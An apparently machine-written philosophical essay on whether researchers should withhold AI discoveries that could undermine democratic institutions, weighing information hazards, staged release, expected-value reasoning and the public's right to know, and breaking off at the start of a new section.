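# Withholding AI discoveries that could destroy democratic institutions: the duty to prevent catastrophe and the case for open publication

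## What it means to withhold an AI discovery to protect a political system

Publication restraint means withholding a research result, delaying it, redacting it or limiting access to it because of the harm it could enable. The question comes up with dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. Biologists and computer-security specialists faced it before AI researchers did. People who find a flaw in important software, for instance, commonly keep it quiet until somebody has had a chance to fix it. By contrast, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes AI research as a field with strong norms of open sharing, which split when the company OpenAI delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse.

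The familiar cases of withholding research involve pathogens, weapons and software flaws, but an AI discovery could also damage the institutions through which a society governs itself. It might help someone manipulate an electorate, fabricate public opinion, unmask a dissident, or take power with fewer accomplices than a coup used to need. To decide whether that danger could oblige a researcher to withhold the discovery, we need terms for dangerous knowledge, the parts of a discovery, and the kind of political harm it might cause.

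### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers the knowledge of how to forge a video of a candidate, but not the forged video itself, which is false information.

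Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A political counterpart would be a file that matches a government's anonymous critics to their real names. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is dangerous even without the data because a capable person can work out the rest. For example, a security service's engineers might only need to know that language models can unmask anonymous writers cheaply to build a tool that does so.

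An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even one already known. Bostrom argues that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so anyone who points one out shortens the search. Voice cloning is well known, but a widely reported warning that cloned voices could deceive voters just before an election might give the idea to a campaign that had never thought of it.

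Remedies for these hazards can conflict. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, a companion paper on fabricated audio, video, images and text, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) note that silence about voice cloning reduces attention hazards. Yet some public alarm may be needed to make telephone companies stop callers from faking their numbers.

Calling a result an information hazard does not by itself justify withholding it. Bostrom catalogued the harms that information can cause, but he expressly declined to estimate how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing.

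### The parts of a discovery

A discovery usually has several parts, and a researcher can publish some and withhold others. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles, and had an AI agent with web search try to identify each person. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The team acknowledges that the share would be lower among users who try to hide their identity, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not hiding. Still, the paper lists surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the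 possible uses.

The team published that finding. It treated the other parts of the discovery differently.

| Part | What it gives someone who wants to misuse it | What Lermen and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| Bare finding | Knowledge that the thing is possible, and roughly how well it works | Published it, with figures |
| Method | A route to follow, for a reader with the skill to rebuild the system | Described it, but the agent only in outline, without exact prompts or tool settings |
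| Code | The same route without the rebuilding | Withheld it |
| Data | Material to train or test a system on, or to exploit directly | Withheld the processed datasets |
| Trained model | The underlying capability, for someone able to run and adapt it | Had none to withhold: the work relied on models already available to the public |
| Usable tool | The capability without the need for skill | Withheld the agent |

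Ovadya and Whittlestone give a similar list and add the harmful uses a researcher has thought of and may or may not write down. Every item is also a matter of degree, since a paper can be more or less exact and a model more or less powerful.

The division matters because each part reaches different people. Ready-to-use software is useful to people with little technical skill or only a weak wish to do harm, whereas a paper is useful to those who can build from it. Ovadya and Whittlestone give two examples from 2019. Researchers had been able to generate fairly convincing synthetic faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it, which made the faces useful for fake accounts. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years by then, but nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, and its inventors had not shared their code.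 Ovadya and Whittlestone call the progression from paper to product an "access ratchet", because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo.

Other teams choose differently what to publish and what to withhold. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts can influence the sources that AI search engines cite. The team reports its measurements because it reasons that defenders need them more than manipulators do, but it will not release the templates for generating content or other tools that would make manipulation easier.

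All this assumes that a discovery can be clearly separated from other research, which may not be true. Two results that are harmless on their own can become dangerous in combination, and a field can move towards a harmful capability in steps so small that no single paper stands out as the one to withhold.

### From full publication to silence

Researchers already take most of the many positions between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Few labs release a fully runnable system with every paper, or even enough detail for easy replication, and Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that the reasons are often practical or commercial. The question is usually how far to depart from full openness, and on what grounds.

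*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to generative AI systems: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release means publishing a result or model in steps, with time between them to watch for misuse and prepare defences. Structured access means letting vetted or monitored users work with a system or dataset without giving them a copy. Timing is a separate choice. A team can set a release date in advance, review the decision every couple of months, or wait for an event such as another group's replication of the result.

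*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed a four-level disclosure ladder for research results: full publication, publication with sensitive details redacted, access for vetted third parties only, and delayed release. Navaie wrote for AI safety research, but the ladder applies well enough to discoveries that threaten political systems. Even at the most restrictive level, the researcher immediately announces that the material exists and why it is not yet available.

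Permanent silence has no place on this scale, and it differs in kind from the options that do. If a team redacts its code, outsiders know there is something to ask for and can dispute the decision, which they can't do if the team never discloses the finding. A more extreme option is not to look in the first place. Bostrom lists lower investment in certain kinds of discovery among the possible responses to a hazard, and it requires no censorship.

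### What would count as a political catastrophe

The kind of political catastrophe that could justify withholding a discovery is a lasting loss of a society's ability to choose, criticise and remove its rulers. Many political harms are real but less serious than this, because society can still correct them. Voters who lose an election can try again at the next one. Courts, reporters and voters can respond to a scandal, even one based on a forged recording. Ordinary polarisation makes citizens furious with one another, but they can still vote a government out.

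The line between a lost election and a political catastrophe is not always clear. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "disinformation ratchet", in which people who spread falsehoods win substantial democratic power with the help of synthetic media, then use that power to further control the public story and undermine attempts at a remedy. They say this path from democracy to authoritarianism is not uncommon. On election night, such a win looks like an ordinary defeat for the other side, and observers may not know for years whether it was the start of a catastrophe.

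Bostrom describes a shorter route, in which a government database works exactly as its builders intended and then passes to a worse government. He asks how useful citizens' emails and search queries would be to a twenty-first-century Stalin, especially those from before his rise, when his enemies had less reason to guard their words. In Bostrom's worst case, advances in surveillance and in the prediction of unrest would help bring about new and permanent forms of totalitarianism. In countries whose citizens cannot remove their rulers today, the definition applies to a discovery that would make this permanent.

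Several kinds of AI discovery could plausibly help destroy democratic institutions. Research on mass persuasion could show how to shift the beliefs of whole populations with messages that machines write and tailor. Work on coordinated false personas could let one operator pose as many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Cloned voices and synthetic video can make a politician appear to say things they never said, and they also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Systems that answer opinion surveys while posing as people could corrupt the polls that governments and parties use to learn what the public wants. Methods for identifying dissidents expose people who criticise those in power under pseudonyms. Automation could let a small group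 seize or keep power without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have otherwise needed.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which uses Mali and Ethiopia as case studies, describes such swarms as a plausible near-future escalation, "emerging rather than entrenched".

### Prudence and openness in the Montréal Declaration

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence has clauses that support both withholding and open publication. The Université de Montréal began work on it in November 2017, and more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders helped to shape its ten principles through workshops. Under one clause of the prudence principle, it is prudent to restrict open access to an algorithm and its public dissemination when misuse of the AI system "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence".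 The democratic participation principle includes the clause "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all."

Whittlestone and Ovadya contrast these two clauses, and the contrast is especially relevant to political harm. The Declaration lists openness, along with public scrutiny, debate and control of AI, as something democracy requires. A researcher who hides a result to protect democratic institutions therefore deprives them of something they depend on.

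As worded, the clauses conflict less than the two authors suggest. They quote the prudence clause without its last words, "to its algorithm". Under the full wording, a lab could honour both clauses by publishing its paper and withholding its code, much as Lermen and colleagues did. The democratic participation principle also contains a similar exception. It requires public authorities to open the code of their decision-making algorithms to everyone, except where misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger.

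A wider gap is that the prudence clause covers public health and safety but doesn't mention elections, a free press or any other part of a political system. It also applies only where misuse is highly probable, though a political catastrophe could be improbable and still grave enough to worry about. The Declaration's lead author told Canada's parliament, in testimony available on openparliament.ca, that the principles have no order of priority, so a reader can't settle the matter by asking which one outranks the other. The Montréal Declaration is meant as an open guidance document, to be revised as knowledge and techniques change, and doesn't supply a ruling.

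There are three competing views on what to do with an AI discovery that could cause a political catastrophe. The first is that researchers have a duty to withhold it. The second is that they should publish it, because secrecy concentrates power and leaves the public unprepared. The third favours releasing it in stages or to selected users. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that such disagreements usually stem more from different beliefs about the risks, whether restriction works and how dangerous future systems will be than from different values.

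In cases of political harm, supporters and opponents of withholding disagree on four questions. The first is how large the damage could be. The second is whether publishing a finding helps those who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse, which is called the offence-defence balance of knowledge. The third is whether withholding works or the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which is called counterfactual possession. The fourth is who should decide: the researcher, the employer, a journal, an independent committee, or the state, which may itself be the party that citizens have most reason to fear.

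## The view that researchers have a duty to withhold

The case for withholding starts from a rule most people accept, that nobody should knowingly help someone else do grave harm. A pharmacist who sells poison to a customer she knows is planning a murder does wrong, even though the customer does the killing. The case for withholding applies this rule to AI research.

1. It is wrong to knowingly enable grave harm without a very strong reason.
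2. Publishing an AI discovery can enable grave political harm.
3. Some of this harm may be irreversible, because people who capture a political system can block its repair.
4. The usual reasons for publishing are not strong enough to justify that risk.

If all four premises are true, a researcher who makes such a discovery should withhold it.

Hardly anyone denies that enabling grave harm is wrong in extreme cases. In *Unacceptable Images*, a chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines research showing that the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish explodes with more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Even people who want science free of moral constraints may agree that the researchers should stop, but they would add that the case is very unusual, since nobody can predict the uses of most research. AI discoveries with political uses are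 rarely like the recipe, because most also have good uses. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) gives the example of behavioural research, which can support a public health campaign or help someone manipulate public opinion.

Publication enables harm when it gives a capability to someone who would otherwise lack it. For the argument to hold, the paper only has to make a takeover more likely, not cause one by itself.

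Supporters of withholding claim that political harm differs from other harms because it may be irreversible. If a paper exposes a flaw in banking software, the banks can repair it while the courts and regulators go on working. After a political takeover, the new rulers may control the courts that would hear a complaint, the broadcasters that would report it and the elections that could remove them. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses a definition of existential catastrophe that covers a permanent and dystopian dictatorship as well as human extinction. He argues that harms from AI, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power, could do far more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to study. Countries have recovered from dictatorship before, so the argument also needs a reason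 why AI would make recovery harder. One such reason would be cheap surveillance that finds opposition organisers before they can act.

John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion is among the most influential arguments for publishing, but Kitcher argues that it can also count against some research. On Kitcher's reading, the freedom Mill cared about most was the freedom to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life, and free inquiry matters largely because it serves that freedom. If a piece of research would take that freedom away, Mill's own reasons count against it. The same reasoning applies to democracy. A researcher can't defend publication as necessary for self-government if publication is likely to end self-government, though it is hard to say how likely that would have to be.

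### Forbidden knowledge in machine learning

In 2020 the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff proposed that machine learning researchers treat some results as "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He meant results that are dangerous because of their consequences, not results obtained through unethical experiments. He thinks whether knowledge is forbidden depends on the time and place. A method for inferring people's sexual orientation, for instance, is more dangerous in a country that imprisons gay people than in one that protects them.

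Hagendorff argues that AI makes dangerous knowledge unusually hard to contain because people can copy software at almost no cost and ready-made tools keep lowering the skill that misuse requires. He adds that researchers can wait for a fix before publishing most software flaws, but some AI results may have no equivalent fix. If researchers found a reliable way to shift a population's political beliefs, no software update could protect that population. He concludes that researchers have an ethical duty to refrain from doing or publishing such work when no remedy exists.

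He doesn't apply this to everything someone might misuse. He would have researchers ask how large and imminent the harm is, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and how aware others are of the danger. He thinks the bare possibility that somebody could do harm is a poor reason for heavy restrictions.

One of his precedents is Pluribus, a program that beat professional players at six-player poker. When Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described it in 2019, they released only an outline of its algorithm because they judged that the risks of releasing the code outweighed the benefits. They wanted to protect the poker community and online poker companies. If that is a good enough reason to withhold code, protecting an election surely is too. But the example supports withholding a tool, not keeping a discovery secret, since Brown and Sandholm announced theirs in a leading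 journal.

Hagendorff lists social manipulation among the areas that can produce forbidden knowledge. Senent and Bueso (2022) develop this point for elections in *The Banality of (Automated) Evil*. Their title adapts a phrase of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that people can take part in terrible acts because they fail to think about what they are doing. In their account, an organisation manipulates an election by collecting data about individuals, training a model to predict how each person will respond to a message, and using automated accounts to spread messages that fit the predictions. To make this harder, they would limit access to large sets of social data and to ready-to-use code. Users might have to register before seeing a dataset, or get a demonstration instead of the full program.

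Their main example is weaker than they suggest. They state that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting company, influenced the 2016 American presidential election, and they describe how it gathered data from the Facebook accounts of almost 60 million users, but they offer no evidence that it changed votes. Bales, who takes the danger of disinformation seriously, thinks such campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

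It is also unclear what a researcher could have withheld. Senent and Bueso credit the company with showing that a dozen Facebook "likes" can predict traits such as impulsivity, but the study they cite is by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell. Hagendorff traces some of the campaign methods to published research in psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits, and the argument for withholding depends on that link. But the personal data came from Facebook, so the company would still have had it if the psychologists had withheld their paper, though perhaps not the idea of how to use it.

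### Giving priority to the worst case

Nobody can say with confidence that a particular AI paper will lead to a takeover, so the duty to withhold needs a principle for acting under uncertainty. The philosopher Hans Jonas offered one in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought modern technology had given people the power to change the whole world without the ability to foresee the results. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that no one may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", which gives the bad forecast priority over the good one when consequences are uncertain and irreversible. People can correct excessive caution later, unlike a catastrophe.

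Jonas's rule concerns threats to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't cover a coup in one country, however disastrous, unless the coup spreads or helps make dictatorship permanent everywhere. Critics have also accused Jonas of authoritarianism because he suggested that tyranny and a "noble lie" might be necessary to halt an ecological crisis. A more sympathetic reading is that he meant to frighten people into changing course while they could still choose to. On either reading, anyone who uses his rule to protect democracy should explain why it wouldn't also justify suspending democracy in an emergency.

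The maximin rule, a more formal way to favour the worst case, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of publishing is a takeover and the worst outcome of withholding is some lost scientific progress, maximin favours withholding. Applied without limits, the rule is absurd, because it would keep people from ever leaving the house, since the worst outcome of a walk is death.

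Maximin is more plausible when nobody has reliable probabilities, playing safe sacrifices little, the alternative could be intolerable and the feared outcome is realistic. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner bases his Core Precautionary Principle (2006) on conditions like these, and he places it midway between weak and strong precaution. AI discoveries with political uses often meet the first condition, but they are less likely to meet the second, that playing safe sacrifices little. If dissidents could protect themselves by reading a paper on how software unmasks anonymous writers, withholding it might harm them greatly.

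*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. If so, a research team would be mistaken to look for the one correct level of caution.

A related disagreement is about why worst cases deserve special attention. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to ambiguity, which applies when people can't assign sharp probabilities, from avoidance of risk, which gives worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. The article argues that avoidance of risk is the better foundation for precaution. If so, better forecasting would not remove the duty to withhold, because a team that knew the exact chance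 of a takeover could still reasonably give it extra weight. But extra weight is a matter of degree, so a large enough benefit could still justify publication.

### Complicity in someone else's wrong

Suppose a researcher publishes a method for identifying anonymous critics, and a government uses it to arrest them. The researcher can blame the officials who made the arrests. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist known for inferring private traits from personal data, gave a similar answer in an interview that Senent and Bueso quote: "I did not build the bomb. I only showed that it exists." They regard this answer as exactly the refusal to think that Arendt described.

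Many moral theories hold that a person's actions matter as well as their results. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, sets out why someone who holds such a theory might discount the harm from misuse. The reasons are that the researcher allows the harm but doesn't cause it, and foresees it without intending it. Most importantly, the harm happens only if another person freely chooses to do wrong, which makes the researcher at most an accomplice.

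Still, blaming the officials doesn't require excusing the researcher, because accomplices can do wrong too. Her share of responsibility plausibly depends on what she knew about the likely users and how easily she could have avoided helping them. A team that sells an unmasking tool to a security service with a record of jailing journalists is in much the same position as the pharmacist, but the comparison doesn't fit a team that publishes in a journal for thousands of unknown readers who mostly mean well. So the rule against complicity gives a researcher a much stronger reason to refuse a particular client than to withhold a paper.

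On a strict view of complicity, the rule could also make silence morally safer than publication, even if publication would protect more people. This is because a researcher who withholds a warning, and so leaves dissidents unprotected, merely allows harm to happen.

### Research that is wrong to pursue but worse to ban

Kitcher argues in detail that some research is wrong to pursue. His example is research into whether women or racial minorities are naturally less suited to certain roles, in a society that has officially abandoned the belief that they are but still partly holds it. His argument depends on two asymmetries. The political asymmetry is that evidence for the old belief would revive it and make life worse for people who are already worse off, while evidence against it would hardly help them. The epistemic asymmetry is that people overestimate how well the evidence supports the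 belief. If the evidence is inconclusive and justifies a probability of about one half, most people will treat the belief as nearly certain. The disadvantaged group can therefore expect to lose from the research whether or not the belief is true, so Kitcher concludes that scientists should not do it.

This argument is hard to apply to most politically dangerous AI discoveries. A tool that unmasks dissidents is dangerous because it works, and it can do harm even if nobody misreads the evidence. Kitcher's conditions fit better where AI researchers claim to detect hidden traits from weak signals. Researchers might claim, for example, that their system recognises political disloyalty from photographs of faces. Even if the evidence were inconclusive, a security service might believe them and question everyone the system flagged. Those people would suffer from the research and gain nothing from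 it.

Kitcher nevertheless opposes a ban. If a government prohibited research on racial differences, people would be more likely to think it was hiding an uncomfortable truth, and defenders of the research could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better. Similarly, if a government banned research on election manipulation, many citizens would wonder what it was hiding.

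That leaves the matter to each scientist's conscience, and Kitcher is pessimistic about that too. The researchers most attracted to a controversial subject are likely to read its history differently, or to believe that their new method avoids the old mistakes. However sincerely they reflect, they will probably decide that his argument doesn't apply to them. AI researchers face a further temptation, since a surprising result can make a career. Senent and Bueso suggest that universities stop rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, so that they have less reason to rush past the ethical question.

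Another reply to Kitcher relies more on open debate. *Two Millian Arguments* draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that a community can overcome bias when its members freely criticise one another's hypotheses and background assumptions. If she is right, the remedy for the supposed disloyalty detector is for other scientists to criticise it publicly. That may well work against a false belief, but it's much less useful against a tool that does what its inventors claim.

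### An expected-value calculation

Another approach is to weigh the possible good and harm numerically. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Douglas illustrates the method with a hypothetical project to find out how a flu virus could spread through the air between people. The knowledge has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000. The expected gain is 2,500 lives and the expected loss is 5,000, so the scientist should not start the project. If the chance of an attack were 2.5%, the gain and loss would be equal.

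Take a political case, also with invented numbers. A team has a method for predicting where large protests will form. Ambulance services could use it to prevent deaths in crowds, and a would-be dictator could use it to stop protests before they start. Suppose the expected benefit of publishing is 300 life-years, where a life-year is one year of life for one person. Suppose publishing also adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a takeover that would cause a loss of 100 million life-years, equivalent to two years of life for each person in a country of 50 million. The expected loss is 100 million divided by 100,000, or 1,000 life-years. This is more than three times the benefit, so the team should withhold the method.

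But the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows.

| Added chance of a takeover | Expected loss in life-years | Expected benefit in life-years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |
| About 1 in 333,000 | 300 | 300 | Neither |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 300 | Publish |

If the probability is ten times smaller, the team should publish. No study could show which of the two probabilities is right, because takeovers are rare and differ from one another, and no one can rerun history with and without the paper. An expert might reasonably call the risk very small, but that describes both probabilities, so it doesn't help the team decide whether to publish.

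The other inputs are also uncertain. A takeover might kill few people and mostly deprive the rest of their freedom, and there is no agreed way to weigh years of life against years without a vote. The result also depends on how much the team morally discounts harm that other people commit. If it counts such harm at less than 30% of its full weight, the expected loss in the original example falls below 300 and publication is the better choice.

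Douglas accepts that problems like these may make expected value an imperfect guide, but he doesn't think they make it useless. Here the team can at least use the calculation to see that it should withhold only if it believes publication adds more than about three in a million to the chance of a takeover. The team can also use it to compare more than two options. Suppose that publishing the finding without the code kept 250 of the 300 life-years and reduced the added risk to one in a million. The net gain would be 150 life-years, which is better than either full publication or silence.

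Estimates also depend on who makes them. Douglas warns that people tend to exaggerate outcomes that affect themselves and underestimate harms to very large numbers of people. Both habits would bias a team that wants to publish towards publishing. He suggests that a committee of experts might do the calculation more efficiently than individual scientists.

### Tiny probabilities and dangerous silences

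A serious problem with this calculation is that if the imagined harm is large enough, even a minute chance of it outweighs every ordinary benefit. Someone might claim that a permanent world dictatorship would cost future generations a thousand trillion life-years. A one in a trillion chance of causing it would then count as a loss of 1,000 life-years, the same as in the example above. On those numbers, a paper on better spelling correction might be too dangerous to publish because it could make some future propagandist slightly more effective.

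One reply is to count speculative benefits as well as speculative harms. Better spelling correction might also help some future resistance movement, and there's no reason to ignore that possibility while counting the harmful one. A more practical reply is that the duty applies only when there is a credible path from the paper to the harm. Kitcher would have scientists give up a line of research only when its harmful consequences are clear, and would favor free inquiry when there is doubt. Douglas mentions a similar rule of thumb, under which scientists proceed as if there were no risk unless there is a clear and present risk of misuse.

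Under these replies, the duty survives but is much narrower, and the size of a catastrophe alone cannot oblige researchers to stay silent. A real danger may therefore fail the test, especially if it is the first of its kind and nobody can yet describe clearly how it would come about. That risk seems acceptable, since otherwise anyone could block publication by imagining a large enough disaster.

The other major objection is that silence can lead to catastrophe too. The philosopher Neil Manson made this point in 2002 against the principle that a merely possible catastrophe is enough to require precautions, arguing that the principle also forbids the precautions, since they might cause a catastrophe themselves. If a security service already knows how to unmask anonymous writers, a team that hides the same discovery leaves dissidents wrongly believing they are safe. Secrecy can also concentrate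 power among those who keep the secrets. Hagendorff himself accepts that scientists who work for intelligence agencies may feel obliged to warn the public about what those agencies can do.

Supporters of withholding can reply that the two dangers often come from different parts of a discovery. A dissident needs to know that anonymous writing is no longer safe, and perhaps what to do about it, but not the working tool, which would mainly help the people looking for her. So the duty to withhold is easier to defend for code and detailed methods than for the bare finding. The reply fails for idea hazards, where the bare finding is all an attacker lacks.

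### Whether the duty covers the research itself

If it would be wrong to publish a discovery, it may also have been wrong to look for it. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) defines the dual-use problem to cover creating knowledge as well as spreading it. He rejects a strong form of what he calls scientific isolationism, roughly the idea that scientists can set aside how others will use their knowledge. The most promising defence of isolationism is a division of moral labour, in which scientists produce knowledge and other people deal with its consequences. Douglas concludes that this defence supports at most a very weak isolationism, with little practical importance for dual-use research.

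Senent and Bueso think the duty can also require researchers not to conduct a study at all. They say nobody should have undertaken the one in which Wang and Kosinski trained software to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs. Hagendorff is less consistent. He tells researchers to refrain from some work, but concludes that limits should apply to how scientists share their insights, not to legitimate research questions. Because machine learning methods have countless uses, he sees no sense in restricting foundational research and would consider limits only on narrow applied subjects such as synthetic media. He admits that even these limits would undermine scientific freedom.

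A practical argument for stopping before the discovery is that the researcher then has no result to guard. Once a result exists, an employee can take it to another company, a hacker can steal it, and an employer or government can overrule the person who wanted to keep it secret.

But researchers usually can't know what they will find. A study of whether language models can identify anonymous writers who are careful might show that they can't, which would reassure dissidents. If the models can, somebody has to find that out before anyone can warn dissidents. A duty not to investigate therefore needs stronger grounds than a duty not to publish. The researchers should be able to foresee a harmful result, and the work should have few good uses. Building a detector of political disloyalty would meet that standard, but testing whether existing AI systems endanger anonymous critics would not, even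 if the team later had good reason to keep its code private.

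## The view that research should be published openly

Supporters of open publication think researchers should publish what they find unless they have an unusually good reason not to. Many of them believe openness helps people defend themselves against attacks, but much of their case doesn't depend on this. They think scientific findings belong to everyone, that a claim nobody can check may be false, and that citizens can't govern a threat they haven't heard of. They also worry that people who keep findings secret may gain power by doing so or use public safety as an excuse for secrecy.

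### Findings as common property

The sociologist Robert Merton held that science depends on a norm of common ownership. Scientists get credit for their discoveries, but the findings belong to the community. Merton called this the "communist norm". Bostrom cites it in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and describes academia's culture of openness as relatively strong.

The norm is appealing in AI because the research depends on so much shared work. A team that finds a way to fabricate public opinion has probably relied on algorithms that other people published, software they gave away, and text that millions of strangers wrote. If the team hides its result, it benefits from this shared work without contributing to it. Many AI researchers feel strongly about openness, and Whittlestone and Ovadya point to the researchers' backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*,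 a journal that launched with closed access.

But common ownership doesn't give every owner a right to everything. People who own a forest together can agree to close part of it, and a scientific community could likewise agree to restrict a dangerous finding. Merton's norm counts mainly against a team withholding a finding on its own. If the finding belongs to the community, the team has no more right to hide it than to sell it. But the community can't discuss a finding it doesn't know about, so even a shared decision to restrict it requires someone to disclose something first.

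### Mistakes that nobody can correct

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who suppress an opinion assume their own infallibility. They may be wrong, and silencing the opinion stops others from showing them their mistake. This argument is about error, while Kitcher drew on Mill's ideas about freedom to argue against some research. A team that withholds an AI discovery assumes that the discovery is real and that publishing it would do more harm than good. The team could be wrong about either, and secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting it.

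One reply to Mill is that acting on a judgement is different from claiming to be infallible. A doctor can refuse to prescribe a drug while admitting that she could be wrong. Researchers who publish also rely on a fallible judgement, and they can't take the paper back. Nor is a working tool for unmasking dissidents an opinion that debate could refute. So Mill's argument doesn't show that withholding is always wrong, but it gives researchers a strong reason to let other people test their judgement, which permanent silence rules out.

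Testing is especially important in AI because many results don't hold up. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a reproducibility crisis, in which scientists who repeat published experiments fail to get the same results. Papers often leave out the code, the datasets or the number of times the team trained its system. The institute adds that results vary from run to run, so a team can find the correlation it wants by luck.

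Suppose a persuasion system has no effect on voters, but each experiment has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. If a team runs 20 independent experiments, the chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The team might then believe it has found a threat to democracy and keep the details secret, so outsiders could not correct the mistake. Meanwhile, rumours of the discovery could make voters distrust a fair election or give a government an excuse to censor political speech.

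Publication lets researchers correct false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will notice the correction. Wang and Kosinski's study claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, leading AI researchers thoroughly debunked it, which they could do only because they had seen it. But the institute notes that the study received a great deal of media attention and that publication gave it a false air of legitimacy.

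A team could instead ask a few trusted experts to check its result in confidence. This would catch many mistakes, but outsiders would still have to trust the experts and whoever chose them. The check would also be limited to what the owner of the secret allows. In 2026 OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assess its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

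### The public's claim to know

Citizens can't decide how to respond to a threat they don't know about, an argument for publication that applies especially to political harm. Suppose a lab discovers that automated accounts can reliably change how people vote in local elections. Citizens could make everyone prove their identity before posting online, which would hurt dissidents and whistleblowers. They could ban some kinds of political advertising, or accept the risk because they value anonymous speech. People reasonably disagree about these options, so no expert can settle the matter for everyone.

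A lab that withholds a discovery to protect democracy takes a decision away from democratic control. That is a loss even if the lab chooses wisely, because nobody elected it.

This complaint came up in late 2026, when the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* describes debates over whether the companies should keep such models for internal use only. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responds that the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Axios relied on unnamed sources, so readers can't easily judge how serious the danger is. This supports Casar's point, because Congress would struggle to regulate a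 risk it knows about only through leaks.

Supporters of withholding can again reply that researchers can tell the public a danger exists without publishing the method. Bostrom argues similarly that society can plan better for advanced AI if it knows what AI projects can do and intend to do, and that it doesn't need detailed technical information for this. Voters considering a law on automated accounts need to know how persuasive the accounts are and what they cost to run, but they don't need the code. Lermen and colleagues gave the public this kind of information about unmasking anonymous writers. Their example answers much of the argument that the public has a right to know.

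But this reply fails in several cases. With an idea hazard, telling the public also tells the attacker. In other cases, citizens can't choose a remedy without knowing roughly how the method works. A privacy law might stop a manipulation technique that depends on personal data sold by companies, but it would achieve little against one that needs only people's public posts.

A warning without evidence may also convince no one. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Anthropic faced a similar problem in April 2026, when it said its model Mythos was too powerful for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws so well. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* points out that Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and stood to gain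 if people believed the results.

The article nevertheless treats the warning as serious, partly because major software companies, including rival AI developer Google, joined Anthropic's effort to repair the flaws. A software company can check whether a flaw in its own product is real. No one could confirm a secret method of mass persuasion so quickly, so a lab that warned of one would have more trouble convincing the public.

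Bostrom describes technocrats who fear that a wide public debate on advanced AI would produce more anger than understanding, as they think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy answer that programmers, executives and officials may have narrow interests. The technocrats' position is particularly awkward when the aim is to protect democratic institutions, because it assumes that citizens are bad at governing themselves.

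### The people who keep the capability

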